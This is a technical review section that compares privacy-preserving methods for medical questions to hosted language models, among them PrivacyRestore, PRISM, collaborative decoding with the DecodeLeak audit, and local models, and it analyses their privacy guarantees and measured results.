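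A message can also reveal its purpose when all its listed values are hidden. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) shows this for local models that consult a hosted one. The hosted model identified the user's purpose 94–99% of the time when the local model sent the full request, and 93–99% of the time when placeholders replaced the sensitive values. Maria's purpose is itself medical, so the provider can infer from any question about ibuprofen and bleeding that someone on her account has a health problem. Hu and colleagues estimated k, the number of people who match a set of details, only for the original messages and left the rewritten ones for future work.

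### P2Skill and who sees the training examples

*P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the system closest to DR-SL. It gives a small local model four written instructions, called skills. The model splits a message into parts, decides where each part should go, rewords the parts that contain personal details, and combines the answers. Parts without personal details go to the hosted model unchanged. Before anything leaves the device, a fixed program checks it for known patterns such as phone numbers.

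Hu and colleagues object mainly to how P2Skill's developers prepare these instructions. The local model practises on example messages. A hosted model, Claude Sonnet, answers each original example and scores the local model's attempt against its own answer, so it receives the personal details in the examples. In normal use, the hosted model should receive only cleaned text, although the cleaning sometimes fails.

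This matters only if the examples are private. Ryu and colleagues used public collections, one of which contains real chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. A hospital could prepare the instructions on invented notes and send nothing confidential. If it used its own patients' notes to get better results, it would need a contract with the provider like Stanford's. DR-SL avoids the problem by using only invented or public text whenever a hosted model helps with preparation, but its outside test then sends every rewritten message that reaches that stage to a hosted model.

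Hu and colleagues did not run P2Skill on their own messages, so nobody has compared the two directly. P2Skill's own results depend heavily on the local model:

| Local model | Identifiers sent, 600 real queries | Identifiers sent, 160 synthetic prompts | Answers at least as good as GPT-4o's, real queries: P2Skill | Same, local model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15.6% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 87.7% |
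| Qwen3.5 2B | 27.3% | 10.0% | 68.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.3% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 65.7% |

The synthetic prompts include medical questions that give the patient's name. The pattern check recognised none of the identifiers the team marked in these prompts, so only the local model could hide them. Llama missed many of the patients' names and sent those messages unchanged.

For the last two columns, a judge model compared each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the original message. With all three models, the user would have got better answers on average by sending nothing and letting the local model reply. Part of P2Skill's shortfall with Gemma came from 60 queries that it left unanswered because it had skipped every part of the message. Filling those gaps with the local model's answers raised the score to 78.5%, still below 87.7%.

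Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose queries too hard for the local model, where a hosted model should help most. GPT-4o is also an old benchmark, and a current hosted model would probably widen the gap. A second judge, Claude Sonnet, was stricter and preferred P2Skill to the local model alone when that model was Llama, but not when it was Gemma.

The result suggests another way for DR-SL to handle messages that fail. Hu and colleagues refer them to a person, who has to choose between the patient's privacy and a useful answer. Carpentier and colleagues' system gives the user the local model's answer instead. Maria would get a reply without telling anyone about tenofovir, but she would have to trust a small model's answer about how the drug interacts with ibuprofen.

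## Removing symptoms and restoring them inside the model: PrivacyRestore

DR-SL could release few medical messages because the answer often depends on the fact the patient wants to hide. *PrivacyRestore* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep such facts out of the text while letting the model use them. The user's device deletes the sensitive symptoms and diagnoses and sends a vector, a list of numbers, in their place. The provider's server adds this vector to the model's internal computation while the model writes the answer.

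The method targets symptoms because they are harder to remove without affecting the model's answer than names, which can be hidden with a placeholder. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with chronic pancreatitis and a family history of pancreatic cancer reports pale stools, dark urine, weight loss, a cough and nausea. Llama 2 suggested pancreatic cancer, but when the researchers deleted everything except the cough and nausea, it suggested bronchitis or pneumonia. Symptoms also suit the method because a fairly short list covers most of those that patients report, whereas no list could cover patients' names.

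### Attention heads and activation steering

A language model processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. For each token, a head gathers information from earlier tokens and outputs a list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering means adding a vector to these activations while the model runs, which changes the model's behaviour without retraining it or editing the prompt.

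PrivacyRestore adds a vector to a model's activations to make it respond as if a deleted symptom were still in the prompt. The same technique cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of leaking private information from 42.5% to 21.5% on synthetic data in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, a 2026 paper on steering models towards privacy norms.

### What the provider prepares

Zeng and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which has 1,024 attention heads. Changing all of them would make the model's answers worse overall, so the provider first looks for the heads most closely tied to the symptoms. For each head and symptom type, it trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether a question mentions that symptom. The more accurate the probe, the more the head's output reflects the symptom.

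The provider then picks one set of heads for all symptoms. If each symptom had its own set, an observer could recognise the symptom from the heads involved. The best number of heads was 175 for one medical dataset and 125 for the other.

Next, the provider trains a restoration vector for each symptom type, with a part for each chosen head, and leaves the model unchanged. Each training example contains a question with its sensitive symptoms removed, the model's answer to the full question, and its answer to the shortened one. Training adjusts the vectors until the model, given only the shortened question, is more likely to give the first answer than the second. Training took seven or eight hours per medical dataset. The provider then publishes the vectors for users' devices to download.

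### What happens to a message

The user marks the sensitive spans. On the user's device, a small language model, BERT, matches each span to a known type, so "My stools sometimes is black" becomes "black stools". BERT's attention scores also give each span a weight, w, as a measure of its importance in the question. The device deletes the spans from the text and combines their restoration vectors:

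Z = Σ wₛrₛ / ‖Σ wₛrₛ‖

Here rₛ is the restoration vector for span s, with the parts for all the chosen heads joined end to end. The double bars mean length, so Z always has length 1. Accuracy on the larger dataset fell from 63.0% to 53.8% when the researchers weighted all spans equally.

The device then adds random noise, N, and sends the result, R, with the shortened question:

R = Z + N, where the probability density of N is proportional to e^(−ε‖N‖)

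This is metric differential privacy applied to a vector instead of an age. Sending one combined vector also hides how many spans the user deleted. On the server, each chosen head h has an output, u_h, at the last token of the question. The server changes it to

ū_h = u_h + ‖u_h‖ · R_h

where R_h is the part of R that belongs to that head. Multiplying by the length of u_h scales the change to the size of the head's own output.

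If a provider had trained a vector for tenofovir, Maria's device could delete the drug's name and send the vector instead. The model could still warn her about her kidneys.

### Accuracy and speed

The two medical datasets, Pri-DDXPlus and Pri-NLICE, come from existing collections of synthetic patients. GPT-4 rated the sensitivity of each symptom from 1 to 5, and the researchers hid those rated 4 or 5. Each test question offers four possible diagnoses, and accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct diagnosis the highest probability. GPT-4 also scored the model's written answers from 1 to 10.

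| Version of the question | Pri-DDXPlus: accuracy | Pri-DDXPlus: written answer | Pri-NLICE: accuracy | Pri-NLICE: written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 64.9% | 5.58 | 80.3% | 5.90 |
| Symptoms deleted | 33.6% | 3.21 | 27.1% | 1.61 |
| Symptoms deleted and restored | 63.0% | 4.47 | 62.2% | 3.67 |
| Noise added to the symptom words instead | 44.7% | 3.31 | 30.0% | 3.01 |

When the model chose among four diagnoses, restoration recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on Pri-DDXPlus and 66% on Pri-NLICE. For written answers, it recovered only about half of the lost score on both datasets. The result for written answers matters more to patients, because their questions do not come with a list of possible diagnoses.

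The researchers kept only questions where deleting the symptoms substantially changed the model's output. Deletion made little difference for most questions in the original collections, which agrees with the data minimisation experiments. This selection makes sense for a test of restoration, but an average question would lose less from deletion than the table suggests.

PrivacyRestore and the methods it was compared with all did worse on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Zeng and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to disturbance. If so, these methods may do even worse on hosted models, which are usually much larger.

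The method also slows the model down, from 41.1 to 26.1 tokens a second on Pri-DDXPlus and from 41.4 to 32.3 on Pri-NLICE. Zeng and colleagues accept this because the main cryptographic alternative, secure multi-party computation, is far slower. There, the device and the server compute the answer together on encrypted data, and neither sees the other's input. This needs no noise and could hide the whole question, but language models rely on operations that are slow to compute this way.

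The paper cites a 2022 system that took 168 seconds for a single run of RoBERTa-Base, a model with about 125 million parameters. Llama 2 7B is more than 50 times as large and has to run once for every token it generates. Later protocols are faster, and some researchers replace the slow operations with simpler approximations, but the paper still describes the approach as impractical for a live service.

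### Where the budget of 2ε comes from

Suppose two sets of symptoms give the vectors Z and Z′. The guarantee limits how much more likely one of them is than the other to produce the vector R that the server receives:

P(R | Z) / P(R | Z′) = e^(ε(‖R − Z′‖ − ‖R − Z‖)) ≤ e^(ε‖Z − Z′‖) ≤ e^(2ε)

The first step follows from the formula for the noise. The second uses the triangle inequality, by which the distances from R to the two vectors differ by at most the distance between the vectors. The last step holds because both vectors have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart.

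Because PrivacyRestore adds noise to a single vector, its bound of 2ε does not grow with the length of the question. This is an improvement over methods that add noise to each word separately, which lose some privacy with every word.

The experiments, however, use ε = 75, so the budget is 150 and the bound is e^150, or about 10^65. In the first section, a factor of 148 already gave very little protection. A factor of 10^65 would allow an observer to become practically certain of the symptoms, so the guarantee alone provides no useful protection.

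### How much protection the noise gives

The worst case almost never occurs in a vector with thousands of numbers, so the actual noise could still protect the user. According to *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2015), the noise has a random direction, and its length follows a Gamma distribution with a mean of n/ε, where n is the number of values in the vector.

Each head in Llama 2 7B outputs 128 numbers, so 175 heads give n = 22,400.

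| Dataset | Heads | n | Average length of the noise (n/ε) | Typical noise along one line (√n/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pri-DDXPlus | 175 | 22,400 | 299 | 2.0 |
| Pri-NLICE | 125 | 16,000 | 213 | 1.7 |

The symptom vector has length 1, so the noise on Pri-DDXPlus is about 300 times as long. A different type of noise would not avoid this, because the 2015 paper proves that this type has the smallest average squared error of any noise that gives the same guarantee and does not depend on the data.

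The length overstates the protection, though, because the noise spreads over 22,400 directions, and an attacker who has downloaded the published vectors can compare two candidate sets of symptoms by looking only along the line between them. The last column shows the typical noise along such a line. Joseph, Kulesza and Yu (2025), in *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ₂ Mechanism*, found that this mechanism's error approaches that of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise as the number of dimensions grows, so the Gaussian formula gives a good estimate.

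By that estimate, an attacker who initially thinks two opposite vectors are equally likely would guess correctly about 69% of the time, or 64% if the vectors are at right angles. This is substantial protection for a single message, even though the bound is useless.

As with Maria's age, the protection weakens if her device draws new noise each time she repeats her question. If an attacker averages the vectors from nine repetitions, the 69% rises to about 93%.

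Protection also depends on the number of heads, which the provider chooses. With one head, the budget would still be 150, but the noise along a line would fall to 0.15, and the attacker could almost always tell two dissimilar vectors apart. A user who knew only the budget could not distinguish this system from the one with 175 heads.

### The same noise reaches the model

The server cannot remove the noise before it adds R to the activations. Spread over 175 heads, the noise vector at each head would be about 23 times as long as the head's output vector, while the symptom signal would be about 8% as long as that output. It is hard to see how a model could still write sensible answers, let alone recover 94% of its lost accuracy.

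The inequality behind DR-SL applies here too, because it covers anything the device makes from the message, including a vector. Any information R gives the model about the symptoms could in principle also be extracted by an attacker with the same data. If there were four equally likely sets of symptoms, the best possible guess from R would be right only about 40% of the time, which is too low to explain a rise in accuracy from 33.6% to 63.0%.

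The most likely explanation is that the experiments used weaker noise than the formula prescribes. The paper's list of symbols mentions vectors normalised separately for each head. If the software also drew noise separately for each head, the noise at each one would have a length of about 1.7, compared with 1 for the signal. The model could then plausibly use the signal, but an attacker could also use it to distinguish two dissimilar sets of symptoms almost every time from a single head. The total budget would be 175 × 150, or 26,250. The code is public, so measuring the noise it adds would settle the question.

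*What Does the Server See?* (2026) found the same conflict in split inference, in which the user's device runs the first part of a model and sends the activations to a server. The paper presents an attack that reconstructs the text from the activations. Adding random noise weakened the attack substantially only when the noise was so strong that the model's accuracy collapsed.

### Attacks on the question and the answer

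Zeng and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reconstruct the deleted symptoms. They measured success with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. An attacker that combined the vector with the shortened question scored 0.009 on Pri-DDXPlus and 0.047 on Pri-NLICE.

These low scores are weak evidence of how well the noise works. When the researchers weakened it by raising ε from 1 to 175, the attacker's score fell on both datasets, although weaker noise should have raised it. GPT-2 may have been unable to interpret the vectors. The paper doesn't report an attack on a vector without noise, which would have tested this, or an attack that compares R directly with the published restoration vectors.

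Another test covers an attacker who has broken into the server and can see the activations after the vector has changed them. It used ε values of 0.01, 0.86 and 2.01, which means far more noise than with the ε of 75 in the main experiments. Its nine scores are identical to nine in the table for a different attack on other datasets, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

PrivacyRestore reports that deleted symptoms rarely appeared in the model's answers, at a rate of about 0.03, and that attackers reconstructed little from the text. It argues that the answers are private because the model samples each token at random according to its probabilities, which satisfies a form of differential privacy. But each token uses some of the privacy budget, so the total grows with the length of the answer, the same problem that the single vector solves for the question. Sampling also hides nothing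 from the provider, whose server calculates the probabilities first.

The test covered only symptoms, but the answer can also reveal the diagnosis, as it could with minimised prompts. In the paper's example, the provider's server would write "pancreatic cancer" in its reply.

### Rare symptoms and unmarked spans

A patient may have a symptom for which the provider has trained no vector. The device then uses the closest type it knows. To test this, Zeng and colleagues limited Pri-DDXPlus to its most common symptom types:

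| Types with a vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (symptoms deleted) | 33.6% |
| 5 | 38.2% |
| 40 | 44.3% |
| 80 | 45.8% |
| 100 | 54.9% |
| 120 | 58.4% |
| All 149 | 63.0% |

Every version did better than deletion alone, but the 40 most common types gave only about a third of the full benefit, so the rarer symptoms matter more than the argument about a short list implies. Substituting a similar symptom could also give a real patient a confident answer about the wrong illness.

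The method assumes that users can mark what is sensitive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* that people often lack the expertise to do this. In their example, a cough is harmless but coughing up blood is sensitive.

PrivacyRestore automates the marking of symptoms. One small model identifies the symptom types in a question, and another, with half a billion parameters, rewrites the question without them. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as when users marked the spans themselves.

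The detector found about 99% of the symptom types, but its task was easy because every symptom came from a fixed list and the training and test questions came from the same collection. Real patients would describe symptoms that are not on the list, for which the detector would have no label. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is higher than both, which is impossible.

Users can also delete too much. When the researchers randomly removed a further 10% of the text from Pri-DDXPlus questions, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 57.5%, and with a further 30% it fell to 50.9%. This 12-point loss is a large part of the benefit of restoration, though the paper calls it minimal.

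### The provider has to cooperate

The threat model covers attackers who intercept a message or break into the server. Zeng and colleagues argue that these attackers could not reproduce the model's computation because the model's parameters and the choice of heads are secret. But someone who has broken into the server may be able to copy both, and the provider already has them.

The provider also trains the vectors, chooses the heads and runs the modified model. Maria could not use PrivacyRestore with a closed service such as ChatGPT, which doesn't let users change its activations. She would need a provider that had built the method into its service, and would have to trust it to choose a sensible number of heads. The provider could not read the deleted words directly, but it would control most of what makes them hard to guess.

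Li and colleagues similarly criticize restoration for tying the user's software to one model on the server. If the provider replaced its model, it would have to train new vectors, and every device would have to download them. Li and colleagues' own system rewrites the sensitive spans as ordinary text, which any hosted model can process.

As with HERALD, a hospital that can run the system on its own servers would do better to give the model the full text. The method is most useful when a provider wants to offer patients a more private service and is willing to change how its model runs.

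### A later attack and an alternative without text

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) ran PrivacyRestore on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the text of the right option, and accuracy was 57.8% on Pri-DDXPlus and 54.2% on Pri-NLICE. A GPT-2 attacker they trained on both the shortened question and the vector recovered 35.5% of the patients' symptoms and 33.2% of their medical history on Pri-DDXPlus.

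This result is much more worrying than those of the original tests, but it does not show how much the vector leaked. PrivacyRestore leaves less sensitive symptoms in the question, and the attacker may have copied some of these or guessed common ones. A comparison with an attacker that saw only the shortened question would have shown how much came from the vector. The attacker was also weak, since it gave the patient's sex correctly only 56% of the time even though the question stated it.

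An attacker trained on vectors with the same noise as the real ones reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.72, though part of that score again comes from text it could already read.

Yoon and colleagues propose PPFT, a system that sends no text from the patient's question. A small model on the user's device turns the whole question into vectors, averages them in groups of four tokens and adds noise. The provider trains its model to read these noisy vectors. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 59.2% on Pri-DDXPlus and 69.8% on Pri-NLICE. The first attacker recovered 10.0% of the symptoms and 1.2% of the medical history.

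Each PPFT vector had the same budget of 150 as PrivacyRestore's single vector. The longest question in Pri-DDXPlus has 106 tokens and produces 27 vectors, so its total budget could be 4,050 in the worst case. The comparison is therefore less equal than it looks, although PrivacyRestore's results suggest that such totals don't reliably predict what an attacker can recover.

PPFT needs at least as much cooperation from the provider, which has to retrain its model to accept vectors instead of text. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that PPFT protects the question but not the answer.

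## Keeping the record on the device: PRISM and the DecodeLeak audit

PrivacyRestore and PPFT send the provider a disguised version of the medical facts. Other systems keep the facts on the user's device and split the work between two models. A small local model processes Maria's full message, including the mention of tenofovir, but has weaker medical knowledge. A much larger hosted model has stronger medical knowledge but receives only part of her message or a cleaned version of it.

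*A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two roles for the local model. A "gatekeeper" cleans the message before the hosted model receives it, as Uzor and colleagues' rewriting tool does. A "guardian" keeps all the private text and asks the hosted model only for general help, such as an outline that the local model fills in with the user's details.

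The local model can run on a nearby computer instead of the phone. *Dynamic Fog Computing for Enhanced LLM Execution in Medical Applications* (Zagar, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) presents SpeziLLM, a toolkit that lets a health app use a model on the phone, on a computer in the same local network or in the cloud. The prototypes ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an iPhone 15 Pro and a MacBook Pro, and used GPT-4 in the cloud. To use a nearby computer, the app finds one on the network, shows that it has permission and sends the question over an encrypted connection. Zagar and colleagues did not measure answer quality. An app built with the toolkit still needs a rule for which questions may leave the local network.

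### PRISM in four stages

Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *PRISM*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their system rates a message, chooses where to answer it, adds noise if the message has to leave the device, and has the hosted model write an outline that the local model completes.

The rating starts on the device, where Presidio or a similar recogniser lists the names, places and dates in the message. Each type of item has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to a risk score. If the message contains "I" or a person's name, PRISM marks every item for protection. It would protect Tokyo in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" but not in "Which country is Tokyo located in?"

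Suppose the recogniser finds Maria's name (weight 0.8), her hospital (0.6) and "three months ago" (0.6). Her risk score is 2.0, and the word "I" marks all three items. A general-purpose recogniser would probably not find the stent or the drugs, because they are not names of people, places or organisations.

A small classifier then chooses between the device, the cloud and collaboration. In Zhan and colleagues' examples, a maths problem goes directly to the cloud, a request to plan a trip on a budget goes to collaboration, and a question from someone diagnosed with bipolar disorder stays on the device. The classifier receives only the risk score and the marks, not the text. Maria's message names no illness, so the classifier's input would be much like that for the trip request, and PRISM would probably choose collaboration. Software that could link tenofovir to the illnesses it treats might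 have kept the message on the device.

In collaboration, the device puts each marked item through randomised response twice. This technique gives the true answer with a fixed probability and otherwise picks another option at random. The first pass may change the item's type, so that a person becomes an organisation, and the second may change its value. With k options and a privacy budget of ε, the device keeps the truth with probability

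e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

By default, each item has a budget of 1, with 0.3 for the type and 0.7 for the value. With three possible types and three values of each type, the device would keep the true type 40% of the time and then the true value 50% of the time. St Anne's would therefore reach the provider unchanged about one time in five. With 100 hospitals on the list, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Maria's message might become:

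> I am Siemens, 67. I had a stent put in at Oxford on Monday and take aspirin, clopidogrel and tenofovir. Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?

In one of the paper's examples, a 28-year-old woman "named IBM" reports headache and dizziness. The device changes the patient's name in these examples but leaves her age, sex and symptoms readable.

The hosted model writes only an outline of at most 100 tokens, which Zhan and colleagues call a sketch. For Maria, the sketch might list the bleeding risk with aspirin and clopidogrel, the timing of ibuprofen and aspirin, and the kidney risk with tenofovir. The local model then uses the sketch and her original message to write the full answer, which is addressed to Maria and mentions St Anne's. Unlike Prεεmpt, PRISM needs no key or table to restore the hidden values because the local model still has the originals.

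The sketch includes the kidney warning only because the provider received the word "tenofovir." If PRISM treated drug names as sensitive, the device might send "metformin" instead, and the sketch would cover the wrong drug. The local model can read the true name, but it could correct the sketch only if it had learned about the interaction. It is also instructed to follow the sketch unless critical details in the message require otherwise.

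### What the PRISM experiments measured

The team wrote 160 prompts, 40 each about medicine, travel, banking and general knowledge, and adapted some of the medical ones from PrivacyRestore's data. Four local models with 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters ran on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 3070 graphics card. The hosted models were GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. GPT-4o also scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives averages across the models.

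| Method | Answer quality | Time | Energy used by the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model receives the full message | 8.14 | 5.1 s | 296 J |
| PRISM | 6.88 | 7.9 s | 687 J |
| Noise on named items only | 5.94 | 21.2 s | 1,771 J |
| Noise on every word | 5.72 | 20.6 s | 1,708 J |
| Local model alone | 5.09 | 17.8 s | 1,574 J |

PRISM closed just under 60% of the quality gap between the local models and the hosted ones. It was also more than twice as fast as the local models alone, because the laptop generated text slowly and had less work to do with PRISM. The energy figures exclude the provider's servers.

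The average overstates how well PRISM handles private messages. A quarter of the prompts were general-knowledge questions with little private information, which PRISM could send straight to the cloud. If those scored 8.14, like the other messages sent in full, the remaining prompts averaged about 6.5. Zhan and colleagues don't report a separate score for the medical prompts or how many prompts took each route. They also state that every pair of models scored at least 6.9, but the local model TinyLlama scored 5.28 with GPT-4o. It scored 7.19 with Qwen3, and the paper does not explain the difference.

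The team measured quality, time and energy, but did not test privacy by attacking the noisy messages, so the case for PRISM's privacy depends on a theorem. Under the theorem, seeing the noisy version of an item can change an observer's odds between two possible originals by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The budgets add up, so the limit for Maria's three marked items together is e³, or about 20. The theorem does not cover unmarked words.

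The paper's own example of why placeholders are too weak also illustrates this gap. Zhan and colleagues describe a man called Bob who walks a black dog after dinner. An observer who reads elsewhere about the owner of a black dog can link the two texts, even with Bob's name removed. A name recogniser would not mark "black dog", so PRISM would also leave that clue in the message.

The formula for dividing the budget also does the opposite of what Zhan and colleagues intend. They want to hide the type of a highly sensitive item, so that an observer can't tell that a word was once a name, but they give the type a larger share of ε, which means less noise. The weights in their worked example run from 0.6 to 0.8. With three types and the formula's tuning parameter set to 1, the device would keep the true type about 53% of the time for an item with weight 0.8 and 48% for one with weight 0.6. The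 value of the more sensitive item does get more noise, which is probably what a patient would want. The default split of 0.3 and 0.7 doesn't fit the formula either, because an item with a weight of at least 0.6 always spends at least 0.6 of its budget on the type.

PRISM's answer quality stayed fairly stable when Zhan and colleagues varied ε from 0.01 (almost pure noise) to 100 (almost no noise). They present this as robustness. It also suggests that the answers hardly depended on the items the device was hiding, which is plausible for names and dates but would not be true of Maria's drugs.

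### Choosing each word together

PRISM still sends the provider a version of the message. In collaborative decoding, the private record never leaves the device in any form, and a local model and a hosted model write the answer together, one token at a time. The hosted model receives only a question with no private information, such as "Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?" The local model receives the question and Maria's record.

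At each step, both models calculate how likely every possible next token is. The system combines the two lists with fixed weights and picks the token with the highest total. In the tests described below, the hosted model's weight was 0.3 and the local model's was 0.7. Suppose the answer so far is "Ibuprofen could be harmful because of your", and treat each word as one token. The percentages are invented:

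| Next word | Hosted model (question only) | Local model (question and record) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| stomach | 40% | 5% | 15.5% |
| kidneys | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| tenofovir | 0% | 50% | 35% |

The combined list favours "tenofovir", a word the hosted model would not have chosen by itself. In other sentences, the hosted model's medical knowledge can shift the choice towards its own top-ranked word.

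Either the provider or the device can combine the lists. If the provider combines them, the device has to send it the local model's probabilities at every step. The provider then sees that the local model gave tenofovir a probability of 50%, along with the words that ranked second and third, such as clopidogrel.

If the device combines the lists, the provider sends its probabilities to the device and gets back only the chosen word, which the hosted model needs in order to predict the next one. The provider therefore never sees the local model's probabilities, but it receives the whole answer one word at a time, including "because of your tenofovir".

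### What the DecodeLeak audit recovered

*Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, August 2026) presents DecodeLeak, an audit that measures how much of the private text the provider could work out in each arrangement.

Its medical benchmark, MedPriv, contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions made from US medical exam questions, not from patient records. The provider receives the question and the four options, while the patient's case stays on the device. In one example, the question is which drug would help a man live longer, and the private text is that he is 70 and has severe heart failure. GPT-5.4 proposed which questions to keep and which words in each case were needed for the answer (the "private evidence"), and people checked its choices.

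The team paired Qwen2.5 72B as the hosted model with Qwen2.5 1.5B as the local one. The reason to accept any leakage is that the two models together answered about 59% of the questions correctly, while the better one alone answered 44.5%.

To measure leakage, the team pooled the 100 most likely tokens from each step of the answer and counted how much of the private evidence appeared in the pool. If the device sent probabilities, the tokens came from the local model's own list. If it sent only the chosen word, the provider had no such list, so the team ran the hosted model on the answer so far and used its predictions. An answer that mentions tenofovir, for example, makes the hosted model more likely to predict words such as "HIV" and "hepatitis".

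| What the device sends | Private evidence in the pool | Private text an attacker rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| The local model's probabilities | 56.6% | 41.1% |
| Only the chosen word | 43.0% | 39.2% |

For the last column, the team gave the pools to the hosted model, asked it to reconstruct the patient's case, and measured how many of the original words it recovered. A second pair of models, from the Llama family, exposed 68.5% of the evidence with probabilities and 58.8% with chosen words, more than the first pair.

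These figures need a baseline, but the reported results do not include an attacker who saw only the question. A long answer can put thousands of different tokens into the pool, and many medical words would turn up there whatever the record said. The evidence list also counts ordinary words from the heart failure case, such as "visits" and "office", which reveal nothing about the man. In other respects the audit may understate the risk, because Zhang and colleagues used a simple prompt for the reconstruction and did not train an attacker for the task.

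### The mitigation and its cost

The team's defence, CoVEIL, runs on the device and weighs each signal's value for the answer against its privacy risk. It measures that risk by the difference between the local model's probability for a word and the hosted model's. A large difference suggests the word came from the record. A setting called λ controls how much weight the privacy risk gets.

| What the device sends | λ | Accuracy | Private evidence in the pool |
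|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, no defence | n/a | 59.3% | 56.6% |
| Probabilities, CoVEIL | 0 | 59.4% | 13.7% |
| Probabilities, CoVEIL | 4 | 53.8% | 7.5% |
| Probabilities, CoVEIL | 16 | 51.9% | 5.8% |
| Chosen word, no defence | n/a | 59.3% | 43.0% |
| Chosen word, CoVEIL | 1 | 56.3% | 40.4% |
| Chosen word, CoVEIL | 2 | 41.4% | 33.2% |
| Chosen word, CoVEIL | 4 | 20.2% | 25.6% |

For probabilities, CoVEIL cut the exposed evidence by three-quarters without lowering accuracy, even with λ at 0, which gives the privacy cost no weight. At that setting, the device uploads one probability per step, the one for the word the two models are about to choose. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not sending the rest of the list.

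The 13.7% counts only what the device uploads, but the provider also has the answer, which CoVEIL does not protect. With λ at 0, the winning word at each step is the same as before, so the answer is the same too. The provider could run the hosted model on that answer, as in the test with chosen words, and its pool would again contain about 43% of the evidence.

A device that sends only the chosen word can reveal less only by changing the answer. With λ at 2, accuracy falls to 41.4%, below the 44.5% the better model gets alone, so Maria would do better not to collaborate. With λ at 4, accuracy is below the 25% expected from random guessing, yet a quarter of the evidence is in the pool. Probably about that much would be there whatever the record said, which would leave about 17 of the original 43 points as real leakage.

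CoVEIL offers no formal privacy guarantee. Collaborative decoding also requires the device and the server to exchange data for every token, and the tests used pairs of models that split text into the same tokens. A provider that does not release its model's probabilities could not take part.

### Why a signal computed from a record can reveal it

A list of probabilities can reveal what is in a record even if it contains no text from it. The local model calculated the list from the record, and a different record would have produced a different list. The provider can compare the list with what its own model predicts for the same question. If its model gives "tenofovir" a probability of almost zero and the list gives it 50%, the word is most likely in Maria's file.

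The inequality behind DR-SL applies here too, because the hosted model can fit its predictions to Maria only if the signal contains some information about her record. The leak also builds up over the answer, because the device sends a new signal for each token and there may be hundreds of them.

Replacing the drug's name with "a medicine that can harm the kidneys" would again reveal less, but the local model would have to choose that phrase itself. In the data minimisation experiments, models were bad at deciding what to disclose.

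### Running everything locally

The device can avoid all these signals by not consulting a hosted model. Answer quality then depends on the local model and the computer that runs it.

*Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models* (Buhr, Seifen and colleagues, 2025), a study from an ear, nose and throat clinic in Mainz, tested three small models on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory and no internet connection to a provider. The models read the doctors' notes on 30 real outpatients and suggested a diagnosis and treatment for each. Three senior specialists judged whether each suggestion could harm the patient. The team added GPT-4o in a second test with ten invented patients.

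| Who advised | Rated hazardous, 30 real patients | Rated hazardous, 10 invented patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic doctors | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 32% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 | 47% | 23% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 53% |

For a three-year-old girl who needed her adenoids removed and drains in her ears, Llama 3 suggested speech therapy and taking out her tonsils. A doctor's advice was rated hazardous only once, when the doctor recommended removing a nasal polyp from a patient who, like Maria, took aspirin and clopidogrel. Buhr and colleagues suspect that the rater was worried about these anticlotting drugs.

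The specialists worked at the same clinic as the doctors and recognised almost every machine-written answer, which may have made them harsher on the models. However, they flagged GPT-4o only once in 30 ratings, so bias against machine-written answers can't explain the whole gap. The three local models date from 2024. The notes were in German, and some of the models occasionally lapsed into English.

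Small models have improved since. *MedPsy* (2026) presents medical models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that beat Google's 27-billion-parameter MedGemma on HealthBench, a test that scores open-ended answers against criteria written by physicians. Three different AI graders ranked the models in the same order. This matters for privacy because a record can stay on the device only if the model runs there, and large models are hard to run on ordinary machines. According to *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model needs 17 to 25 GB of memory even after compression, while a consumer graphics card has 4 to 16 GB. Such a model can run on a computer's main processor and ordinary memory instead, but more slowly. The weights of a 4-billion-parameter model take up about 2 GB when compressed to four bits per parameter, which a recent phone can hold.

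Local models do best on narrow tasks for which a hospital can train them. The *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) reports that, on a single 24 GB consumer graphics card, a small model fine-tuned on radiology reports matched a leading hosted model at extracting facts from them. This agrees with the Stanford lung study.

In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) tried the same approach on 2,083 emergency cases. After further training, several models with up to 8 billion parameters beat Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at judging how urgently a patient needed care and at choosing the right specialist. The best urgency scores were about 66%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common level. The comparison favours the local models, because the team trained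 them on about 1,250 cases from the same collection and gave the Claude models only instructions. The local models still had difficulty with diagnosis, which requires broad knowledge.

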